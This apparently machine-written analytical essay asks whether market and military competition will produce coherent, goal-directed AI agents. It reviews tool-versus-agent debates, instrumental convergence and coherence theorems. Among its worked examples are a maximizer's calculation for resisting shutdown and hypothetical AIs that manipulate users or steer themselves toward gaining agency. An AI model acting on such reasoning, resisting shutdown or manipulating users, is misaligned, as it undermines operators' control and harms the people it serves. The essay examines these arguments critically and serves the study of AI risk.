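# Will Competition Produce Coherent AI Agents? The Argument from Markets, Militaries and Long-Horizon Training

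## The old rebuttals and the claim that competition will make them apply

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does not harm the people who build and use it. In much of its early literature, from the 2000s and the first half of the 2010s, one person proposes a simple precaution, such as building machines that only answer questions or keeping an off switch within reach. Another person works out how a very capable machine with a fixed objective would respond, and usually concludes that it would find a way around the precaution.

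Critics later objected that these rebuttals apply only to one kind of machine, and that people may build another kind. Defenders answered that what people build at first hardly matters, because companies and armies compete and the more effective system wins. They believe that system will be the kind the old rebuttals describe. If they are right, warnings from before large language models still hold; otherwise, each warning needs a new argument.

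### The words in dispute

People on both sides have used the central terms loosely, and some of the disagreement goes away once the terms have fixed meanings.

A *tool AI* returns information or plans and leaves people to act on them. For example, a program might read an X-ray and list likely diagnoses for the doctor. An *agent AI* chooses and carries out actions itself, over several steps, to complete a task. A coding agent fixing a bug edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. The distinction depends on who acts, so a tool AI can be more intelligent than an agent AI.

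An *expected-utility maximizer*, a figure from economics and decision theory, is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value under one consistent ranking of outcomes. In symbols, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the number that the ranking assigns to it. Given a choice between 40 points for certain and a coin flip for 100, a maximizer that values points one for one takes the flip, because 0.5 × 100 is more than 40.

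*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) uses *goal-directed* to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A delivery robot that takes the ramp when the lift is out of order is more goal-directed than one that waits at the lift until its battery dies. *Coherence* means that a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences and do not work against each other. A purchasing program is incoherent if it pays a fee to swap supplier A for supplier B, then pays another fee the next day to swap back although nothing has changed.

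Coherence and goal-directedness are different properties. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why, following an objection by the safety researcher Rohin Shah that for any history of behavior, some utility function rates that history above all others. For example, a thermostat stuck on full heat perfectly maximizes a utility function that values being stuck on full heat. So we can't infer that a system steers toward anything just because a utility function fits its behavior. The old rebuttals work only if the system's preferences are about how the world turns out and stay the same from one situation to the next.

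Finally, a *heuristic bundle* is a system whose behavior comes from many context-dependent habits, with no single overall goal. For example, a chatbot might apologize when a user complains, write code when given code, and refuse when a question mentions explosives, with no common aim behind these habits. An agent AI can be a heuristic bundle, and much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

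### Google Maps as a model for superintelligence

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, about the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small nonprofit that warned of superintelligent AI and hoped to work out how to make one "friendly". As Karnofsky understood its case, a future general AI would probably have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world to fit it, so everything depended on getting that function right. He wondered why the machine had to act at all. If a computer can calculate what would follow from different actions, its programmers can have it report the results without acting on them.

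In emails after the call, published with the transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky wrote the idea as a few lines of mock code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the best action so far. The last line reports the best action found. He thought people or computers could already do most of this, and that only the prediction function had to be superhuman.

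Karnofsky (2012) made the proposal famous in a long critique of the institute on the discussion forum LessWrong. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings and asks again. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. He argued that wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, as they can in nearly all existing software, they can choose to have the software summarize instead of act.

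He concluded from this that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option highest, but that there was no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring anything about. He called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He also distinguished his proposal from "Oracle AI", which its critics generally pictured as an agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. But he had told Tallinn that a superhuman tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, and he feared that user more than the software.

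Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012, partly by examining the last line of the mock code, "Report the best action." A programmer has to turn that instruction into something a machine can compute, perhaps choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. This objective depends on the user's state of mind, and a strong enough search will find odd ways to meet it. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Scoring answers by their outcomes instead of their accuracy creates a different problem, since a false answer might then lead the user to the highest-scoring outcome.

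His other points had less to do with objectives:

- No program can go through all possible actions, so a superhuman planner has to search cleverly. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. By his account it took researchers fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and fifteen more to find a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. A planner that improves on such work must do original computer science and write its own code, which is a long way from ranking routes on a map.
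- People often cannot check the output. Ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it moved a pawn, and the honest answer is a tree of billions of move sequences.
- Most software does not advise anybody. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Human advice is frequently too slow or too costly for what it adds.

The suicide example assumes a display step that searches over possible answers for their effect on the reader. The display in Google Maps just draws a line on a map, and Karnofsky can fairly say that a tool whose second step maximizes something is not the tool he proposed. But a plan for curing a disease is much harder to show than a route, and a program that has to make such a plan intelligible may need some model of the person reading it. Their disagreement about deception seems to depend mainly on whether it does, and neither man settled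 that question. The point about checking applies even if the machine is not a maximizer, because a bundle of habits can also produce a plan that nobody is able to verify.

In a reply in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky argued that a badly specified program goes wrong in much the same way whether it is called a tool or an agent. But he explicitly declined to rule out some difference in safety between the two.

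### "Just switch it off"

The off switch is a cleaner test, because the standard reply to it rests almost entirely on what a maximizer would calculate.

Suppose a machine ranks outcomes only by whether a certain task gets done (value 1) or not (value 0). If left running, the machine has a 90% chance of finishing the task. If its operators switch it off, there is a 10% chance that somebody else finishes it. Complying when an operator reaches for the switch is therefore worth 0.1. If an attempt to block the switch succeeds with probability *q*, the attempt is worth 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. That exceeds 0.1 for every *q* above zero, so the machine resists even at odds of a thousand to one, provided a failed attempt carries no penalty. It does so without anyone having programmed it to fear death, and the same calculation would lead it to resist for nearly any task.

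Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of this idea, arguing that such behavior follows from the nature of goal-driven systems and does not have to be put in by their designers. Bostrom (2012) named it the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. The institute's own *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) used it to warn that most goals would give an agent incentives to deceive its operators and to resist attempts to change or debug it. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still makes the argument, stressing that the danger comes from indifference and does not require malice.

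The same argument may not apply to a heuristic bundle, which may lack everything the calculation assumed: a ranking of outcomes that extends past shutdown, a place in that ranking where its own shutdown counts as a loss, and a way of weighing odds that is the same here as everywhere else. Its response to a stop command depends on which habit the situation triggers. If the training data contained many tasks that ended on request, the system probably stops. If training mostly rewarded finished work, it may keep going, and rewording the command may change the result. The rebuttal therefore no longer predicts what such a system will do. This doesn't prove the system is safe, and an operator might well prefer one that predictably resists to one that may cooperate but is unpredictable.

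Yudkowsky and a reader debated this point in the comments under his reply. The reader imagined a chess program with a crude patch that made it rescue its light-squared bishop from any threat before doing anything else except saving the king. He asked why the program would come to act as if the patch weren't there. Yudkowsky answered that the patch was much harder to write than it sounded. He asked whether the program would assume that the opponent also valued the bishop, and whether the opponent would learn about the weakness and exploit it. The reader said this missed his point, which was that he could discard consistency and the program would not act to restore it. "There's no law saying you must build only consistent AIs," he wrote. He conceded that such a machine might be stupid in some respects and easy for people to manipulate.

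That concession gives the defenders a possible reply. Even if no law rules out inconsistent machines, market competition could well discourage people from building them if inconsistency makes the machines worse at their jobs.

### The charge, and the answer from competition

Karnofsky had already made the critics' charge in 2012, writing that the idea that a central utility function would drive a general AI was "simply assumed". When he asked for the argument, people sent him to Omohundro's paper, where he found that the definition of artificial intelligence already required a system to have goals and act in the world to achieve them. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was on the 2011 call and had a similar worry. He thought it most likely that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply at all to what happened. Shah later described the assumption as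 hard to question because writers on AI risk so rarely stated it, and instead drew inferences that only made sense if the machine was goal-directed.

Yet Shah also thought a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency. He denied only that mathematics requires it. So part of the dispute is now about what competition will produce rather than about logic.

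Tallinn had raised this in the 2011 emails. He suggested that when several groups run rival tools, each comes under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time its tool spends waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it irrelevant, because he expected the first group to switch on such a tool to win outright. A greedy owner with that lead, he argued, would ask the tool for superweapons rather than let it act by itself. In the 2012 post he added that a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent for the sake of power would also ignore theories of friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. Both answers have some force, but they do not address ordinary commerce, where no one has a decisive lead and people hand over control to get work done on time, not out of recklessness or a desire for conquest.

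Spelled out, the defenders' answer has three steps.

1. **Competition favors agents over tools.** A system that acts does not have to wait for anyone's approval, so whoever lets it act gets more done. "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," wrote a commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool argument. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, holds that agents will be more intelligent as well as more profitable.
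2. **Competition and training make agents coherent.** An agent whose choices undo each other wastes money and time and loses to one that doesn't. Developers also train models on long tasks and reward the result at the end, which should favor whatever steers reliably toward results.
3. **Coherent agents of that kind have the traits the rebuttals rely on.** They have preferences about the world beyond the task in hand, shutdown counts as a loss by those preferences, and they act on that.

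*The problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), briefly argues that goal-oriented behavior is economically useful, that the leading companies are trying to produce it, and that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing. That may be right, but a system could be goal-oriented in this sense and still fall well short of a maximizer. A person can persistently pursue a degree for four years and have muddled preferences about nearly everything else.

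The argument needs all three steps to hold, so it can be much weaker than it feels even if each step is plausible. If each has an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all three hold is 51%. The argument can also fail at quite different points.

Agents might fail to displace tools. Gwern's essay itself lists regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures as things that could slow or stop adoption. The evidence here is mostly what customers buy, how many actions they let a system take without approval, and whether armed forces keep a person involved in decisions that must be made quickly.

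Agents could also take over but remain bundles of habits. Companies have competed for centuries, and large ones still have departments that work against each other, which is a reason not to assume that competition will make agents coherent. Theorems about how others can exploit inconsistent preferences bear on this question, as do experiments that give a model the same problem many times and measure how much its answers vary, particularly as models get larger and tasks get longer.

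Agents might also become coherent without the troublesome traits. A modern chess engine is relentlessly goal-directed and, within the game, about as coherent as software gets, but it has never acted to keep itself running, because it ranks moves only by what happens on the board. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. That inference needs separate support. Relevant evidence comes from experiments that give a model the chance to resist shutdown or collect resources it does not need, from incidents with deployed agents, and from what buyers demand, since a customer may pay extra for a system that stops when told.

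## The argument that agents outcompete tools

Most of the case for the first step comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern wrote against Karnofsky's proposal that software should report its calculations and leave the acting to people. In the first half, he argues that agents make more money because a person who has to approve every action slows everything down. In the second half, he makes the more surprising argument that agents will also be better at answering questions, the one job a tool is supposed to do. If he is right, a company that sticks to tools for safety will be slower and get worse answers.

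Despite the title, the argument doesn't require any software to want anything. The customers do the wanting.

### The reviewer as bottleneck

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a part that takes up a fraction *f* of the total time becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

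The term 1 − *f* is the share of the total time that the improvement doesn't affect, and it limits the overall speedup. If people spend half the total time reviewing a program's decisions, *f* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program makes the whole process only 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast. If review takes 5% of the time, the limit is 1/0.05 = 20. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Speeding up the program can at most double the speed of each decision, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals that trade without human review.

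The temptation to drop the reviewer also grows as the machine improves. Take a job of 100 minutes, made up of 95 minutes of machine work and 5 of human review:

| Machine speed | Machine time | Review time | Total | Speed-up so far | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 min | 5 min | 100 min | 1× | 1.05× |
| 10 times as fast | 9.5 min | 5 min | 14.5 min | 6.9× | 1.5× |
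| 100 times as fast | 0.95 min | 5 min | 5.95 min | 16.8× | 6.3× |

With the original machine, review takes five minutes of a hundred-minute job, and hardly any firm would take a risk to save that time. Once the machine is a hundred times as fast, the same five minutes make up 84% of the job, so the firm has more reason to skip review even if it cares about safety as much as before.

But Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, and many businesses care more about how many jobs they finish in a week. They can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, or check only one job in twenty. Review then adds to the wage bill but no longer limits output. This works for an insurer that processes claims overnight, but not for a trading firm that needs each decision quickly, because adding reviewers doesn't make any single review faster.

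The law matters most when each action depends on the result of the last. Suppose a coding agent needs 200 steps of ten seconds each to fix a bug, which is about 33 minutes. If a programmer takes a minute to approve each step, the job takes almost four hours. If she reads only the finished fix, it takes 33 minutes plus one review. So competition will probably remove approval of single steps first, and review of the result can survive for much longer. But a system that works through 200 steps by itself is already an agent, even if somebody reviews the result, so a firm can replace all its tools with agents and still have a person decide what to release.

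Gwern also argues that human reviewers eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. By his account, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. He suspects something similar in aviation, where human error causes most accidents, and doubts that having a pilot oversee the autopilot makes flying safer on balance.

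The chess example is much better evidence than the aviation one. Accident statistics include the crashes pilots caused but not the ones they prevented. In chess, the human's contribution can be tested directly by having a program play against the same program with a human partner. But chess results are instant and undisputed, and a lost game harms nobody, so chess is weaker evidence about jobs where a mistake might surface two years later in court.

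He also points out that people mostly want the result a tool helps them reach, rather than the tool's output. A driver asks for directions because she wants to arrive, and she doesn't need them if the car drives itself. YouTube once used a model that predicted which video a viewer would watch next, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The lead author of that work called it YouTube's biggest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead viewers toward a different state instead of offering them what they already knew. Nothing obvious changed for viewers, who still chose from a list of suggestions.

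### Why acting could make a better predictor

Gwern defines actions broadly. They include moving a robot arm or sending an email, but also a neural network's choices about which part of an image to examine closely, how much more computation to spend on a hard question, which example to train on next, or what to look up in a database. He argues that a system that learns to make such choices will outperform one whose designers fixed them in advance.

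The clearest case is active learning, in which a learner chooses its own data. Gwern cites a result from a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles. To illustrate it, suppose a manufacturer wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test shows only whether the glue held. If the test temperatures are random, the gap between the hottest success and the coldest failure shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so narrowing it to a fraction *e* of the range takes on the order of 1/*e* tests. A learner that picks its own temperatures tries 50 first, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and halves the gap every time, so it needs only on the order of log(1/*e*) tests. Finding the temperature to within a thousandth of the range takes about ten tests instead of something like a thousand, and a millionth takes about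 twenty instead of a million.

Few real problems are this simple. The glue has a single threshold, no test gives a false result, and the learner can try any temperature. If an early test gave a wrong result, the search would continue in the wrong half and never find the threshold. Gwern presents this as a toy problem, and for more ordinary adaptive experiments he mentions gains of 50% or more over naive designs. Those gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the one in the glue example.

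Agents can also gather data that existing datasets lack. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached about professional level by learning to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman after playing against itself, where it met positions and tactics that weren't in the records. Gwern adds that a program trained only on human games can have serious trouble with an opponent who simply mirrors its moves. Good players never try anything so bad, so the records contain no examples of how to punish it. The problem is worse in robotics. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that dataset would have nothing to learn gripping from. A system that can move the arm gets slightly closer, learns from that, and tries again.

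He concedes that all this is harder to build, sometimes uses more data, and can need far more computing power for training. He still expects the better results to outweigh these drawbacks as hardware improves and the tasks become more valuable.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent may decide to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. So if T is the set of behaviors open to a tool, A is the set open to an agent, and V is the value of a behavior, then T lies inside A and

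max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The inequality is correct, since adding options can't make the best option worse. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas companies choose between systems that someone has managed to train.

Gwern states two assumptions that would close the gap. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and its horizon must be long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Neither is guaranteed. For example, a medical system that answers doctors' questions and can also order tests has to learn when another test adds nothing. If it sees few cases of a rare disease, it may order useless tests for years, and a system that can't order tests would do better in the meantime. Exploration can also hurt results at first, because an untested option is often worse than the known one, and a firm with a six-month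 contract may never recover the loss.

Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools will be equally intelligent.

It also leaves open what belongs in V, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose reviewing a job costs *c* and catches a mistake in a fraction *p* of jobs, and each of those mistakes would have cost *L*. The review pays for itself if *pL* exceeds *c*. If a review costs $20 and catches a $500 mistake once in a hundred jobs, it saves $5 per job and a sensible firm drops it. If the mistake would cost $50,000, the review saves $500 per job and the firm keeps it. *p* should fall as AI improves, and in advanced chess it in effect became negative, since the reviewer introduced mistakes. But *L* can rise, because a firm that trusts its agent with larger payments or wider access loses more from a single error.

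An agent that has learned not to act is also worth less to some buyers than a system that can't act. If a system can't change prescriptions, a hospital knows it won't, without having to trust the system's training. The menu argument doesn't account for this because it assumes that an unused option is harmless.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in *Tools want to become agents*, but he argues from the content of a tool's advice, while Gwern argues from what developers and customers will choose. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using only the money, energy and influence she already has, her resources also include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. The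 tool might become an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or indirectly, because the plan keeps people consulting it and following its advice.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent, because that would disobey the order to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. The instruction limits what the program does now, but not what happens after a person carries out the plan. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't send a driver to Timbuktu when she wants directions to Tunbridge Wells.

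Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one about agents with limited aims. He was confident that he could construct a toy tool whose top plan was to become an agent, and said the real question was how far the toy case generalizes. That depends largely on how widely the tool searches. A route planner searches only over roads, so its own software is never among the options. A system that plans across a whole business could easily consider using itself more. A person still has to accept the plan, which is where Armstrong's argument connects to Gwern's. If someone asks a chatbot how to process ten thousand invoices, "give me access to the mailbox and let me do it" is an honest answer and quite possibly the best one. The chatbot doesn't need to deceive the customer, who may be glad to agree.

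### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the first half of Gwern's essay but made the most direct challenge to the second. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared intelligence to physical strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 meters in under twenty seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. A forklift provides strength without having goals of its own. He proposed that language models are forklifts for intelligence, which any driver, human or artificial, can use for its own goals.

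A follow-up on Windows on Theory (2023) estimated how much training goes into each stage of a model's development. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, making a trillion or more small adjustments to its internal values. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions, sometimes with reinforcement learning, using fewer than a million adjustments. More than 99.9% of the training therefore goes into a predictor that has no goals, although it can play a character who has them. Barak agreed with Gwern that agents are more useful, and he thought fine-tuning makes a huge difference to usefulness, noting that small, well-tuned models could compete reasonably well with models that had ten times the parameters and used about a hundred times the training computation. But he denied that agents will be more intelligent, writing that "Intelligence and usefulness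 are not the same thing."

If he is right, only the thin layer on top of the system needs safe goals, and a badly behaved agent has no automatic advantage in intelligence over its rivals, because they can all use the same underlying tool. He didn't find this entirely comforting, since a powerful enough tool can kill people even if it has no goal of harming them.

Barak addressed the obvious counterexample, AlphaGo. He imagined a language model that simulates future scientific literature by writing, reviewing and revising papers. He thought the model could become very powerful while remaining a tool, but admitted that this was not certain once a model's outputs feed back into its inputs.

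Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Barak measures it by training computation when comparing models of the same general design, so the stage that uses the most computation supplies the most intelligence more or less by definition, which he notes could look like a tautology. Gwern measures intelligence by results on hard problems, so a stage that uses little computation but greatly improves the results counts as a large gain. Gwern also makes the distinction between predictor and agent less sharp, observing that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text, much of which describes people pursuing goals.

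### What reinforcement learning has added since

Barak's 99.9% described the models of 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. The newsletter's later *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months all the gains came from the training added afterwards. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported a similar shift at a company that supplies training data to several large developers. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding editor, disclosed that it had used more computation on reinforcement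 learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base. This is weak evidence, since it is a marketing blog's account of a single model. If it is accurate, most of that model's intelligence, measured in Barak's unit, would come from the layer added after pretraining, which he called thin.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much a model learns from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning on a hard task, it may write a million tokens and then receive only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. The paper estimates that reinforcement learning at the frontier yields something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation, and that the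 ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. So the more agent-like kind of training is also the less efficient, and it depends on a predictor that has already learned a great deal.

*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* suggests how so little information could have produced so much improvement. It separates two effects of reinforcement learning on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. When models with and without this training used the same number of tokens, the training added only about 6 percentage points. But it also taught the model to make productive use of chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Choosing how much computation to use on a question is one of the "actions" on Gwern's list, and he was right that learning to make this choice improves the answers. Barak can reply, probably correctly, that the model was using its extra time to apply knowledge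 from pretraining.

The strongest point in favor of tools is that a company can train a model by reinforcement learning and then sell it as a tool. A model that has learned to reason for an hour about a proof can print the proof and stop. Gwern's essay treats a tool mainly as a system that never acts, even in training, and tools by that definition have fallen behind. But if a tool only has to leave actions to people once it is in use, it can have nearly all the intelligence that reinforcement learning provides. It still can't run experiments or test code itself, so it misses whatever it would have learned by acting during the job.

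### Small freedoms and large ones

The actions in the second half of Gwern's essay are also mostly tiny. The glue tester and the program that tunes its own learning rate each pick a number, in the glue tester's case between 0 and 100. Nobody expects either to resist its operators. A system can make thousands of choices like these without having a plan for anything outside the computation.

One of Gwern's own examples suggests that a system can be very useful with only a little freedom. Suppose a scheduler assigns each job arriving at a large bank of servers to a random queue. If it instead checks two random queues and assigns the job to the shorter one, the longest delay falls dramatically. Checking three or more adds comparatively little. Not every problem works like this, but where one does, a customer can get most of the benefit from a system with very narrow powers and has no commercial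 reason to give it more.

Speed and breadth are also separate. A trading program may place thousands of orders in minutes without anyone reviewing each one, yet a firm can restrict it to placing, changing and canceling orders in certain markets, up to a fixed amount. Gwern's claim that "agent AIs want more agency" depends on customers having a reason to keep widening such limits. Trading firms may have none, because the narrow system already does the job. A system that manages a project is harder to confine, since its owner can't list in advance everything the project will require.

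Gwern tries to close this gap with Karnofsky's favorite example, Google Maps. Google tests changes on its users, watches what they do, and keeps whatever increases usage. Drivers act on the routes, which changes the traffic and therefore the next set of routes. He argues that, viewed abstractly, the tool has evolved into an agent with a hidden reward, whether Google likes it or not. This is a fair warning that a tool affects the world a good deal when millions of users follow its directions. But it goes too far as a claim about the software, because Google's staff do part of the testing and selection. By that standard, a newspaper that drops its least-read column is also an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes Karnofsky's proposal from anything else.

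### Whether general intelligence has to act

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, say in *From AGI to ASI* that artificial general intelligence does not, in theory, have to be "agentic". By artificial general intelligence they mean a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. They discuss oracles that answer questions without goals of their own, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations without trying to change anything, and "myopic" systems that pursue only immediate rewards. On capability, they are closer to Karnofsky and Barak than to Gwern.

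But they expect the market to favor agents, as Gwern argues. They write that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight "remains a significant driver toward autonomy", and that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. Elsewhere in the paper they explain that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use. They also say that accidents, regulation and public backlash could slow the move to autonomy, but that economic and military rivalry might override these constraints. These are all forecasts rather than measured results.

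They add a complication for anyone who hopes to build only tools. An oracle whose answers can affect later events is an agent whose only actions are its words. If its goal is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer users toward easier questions. This is close to Yudkowsky's old worry about the display step, and both worries require a system that chooses its answers for their effects. A system trained only to match a fixed body of text gets no reward for changing what happens next. The worry applies more to models that developers train on users' reactions.

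### The first step on its own

The economic half of the argument is considerably stronger than the half about intelligence, and it is enough to support a modest version of the first step. When a job consists of many dependent actions, the results are easy to check, and mistakes are easy to undo, a firm that insists on approving every action will lose to one that doesn't. Much software work fits this description, and the evidence that agents can do the job is also strongest there. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published studies, finds demonstrated autonomy on coding and various technical tasks, but treats its extension to very different domains as an untested inference.

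The argument does not support the stronger conclusion that tools will disappear. In some jobs, most of the delay comes from waiting for a clinical trial or a court date, so removing the reviewer saves almost no time. In others, a single mistake costs more than years of review. Tools can remain in use in both kinds of job and keep most of the intelligence that comes from reinforcement learning.

Neither half of Gwern's argument requires the winning agent to have consistent preferences. A coding agent that fixes a bug by working 200 steps without approval has replaced the tool, even if the agent is a bundle of habits.

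## Whether competition punishes inconsistent preferences

The oldest support for the second step, that competition makes agents coherent, is a thought experiment from decision theory in which inconsistent preferences lead to losses.

### The money pump

Suppose a company's purchasing agent rents storage space by a simple rule. If two warehouses differ in monthly rent by less than $10, it prefers the nearer one. Otherwise it prefers the cheaper one. Three warehouses are available:

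| Warehouse | Distance | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 km | $116 |
| B | 10 km | $108 |
| C | 15 km | $100 |

The agent prefers A to B because their rents differ by only $8 and A is nearer. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But C's rent is $16 lower than A's, so the agent prefers C to A, and its preferences form a cycle.

A broker who controls all three leases and knows the rule can profit from this through what decision theorists call a money pump. The agent starts with A. The broker offers to swap A for C for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts. The agent then accepts offers to swap C for B for another dollar, and B for A for a third. It is back in warehouse A and has lost $3. If it has $100 to spend on fees, the broker can repeat this 33 times and leave it with $1.

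The simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that it would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave it with A. It prefers C to A, so it stops after the first swap, having paid a dollar for a warehouse it likes better. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

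### From sure losses to expected utility

Coherence arguments extend this idea from circles to every other departure from expected-utility maximization. They conclude that an agent which avoids all such predictable losses must be choosing as a maximizer would. The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they meet four conditions:

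- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
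- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

To turn this into a prediction about AI, the defenders also claim that an agent is open to sure losses if it breaks any of the conditions, and that a sufficiently capable agent won't keep suffering those losses. Critics have challenged both claims and questioned whether the conclusion would matter if it were true.

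### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah made the last of these objections, which the thermostat stuck on full heat illustrates, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. His utility function is 1 if every action so far matches the system's own policy and 0 otherwise, so any system maximizes it by following its policy.

A robot that only twitches on the floor passes this test, and so does the purchasing agent. If its utility function values holding A, then C, then B, then A again, it got exactly what it wanted for its $3. In Grace's everyday version, a traveler pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

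So a money pump shows a mistake only if we already know something about what the agent cares about. A later post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, makes this assumption explicit by assigning value only to the final state. With that restriction, coherence does exclude some behavior. If the purchasing agent cares only about which warehouse it holds in December and how much money it has left, and prefers more money to less, it can't rank A with $97 as high as A with $100. Without the restriction, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, as the post points out. But an agent that cares about distant results and not about the steps on the way is most of what the old rebuttals require. The theorem assumes the agent has these preferences, so competition or training would still have to produce them.

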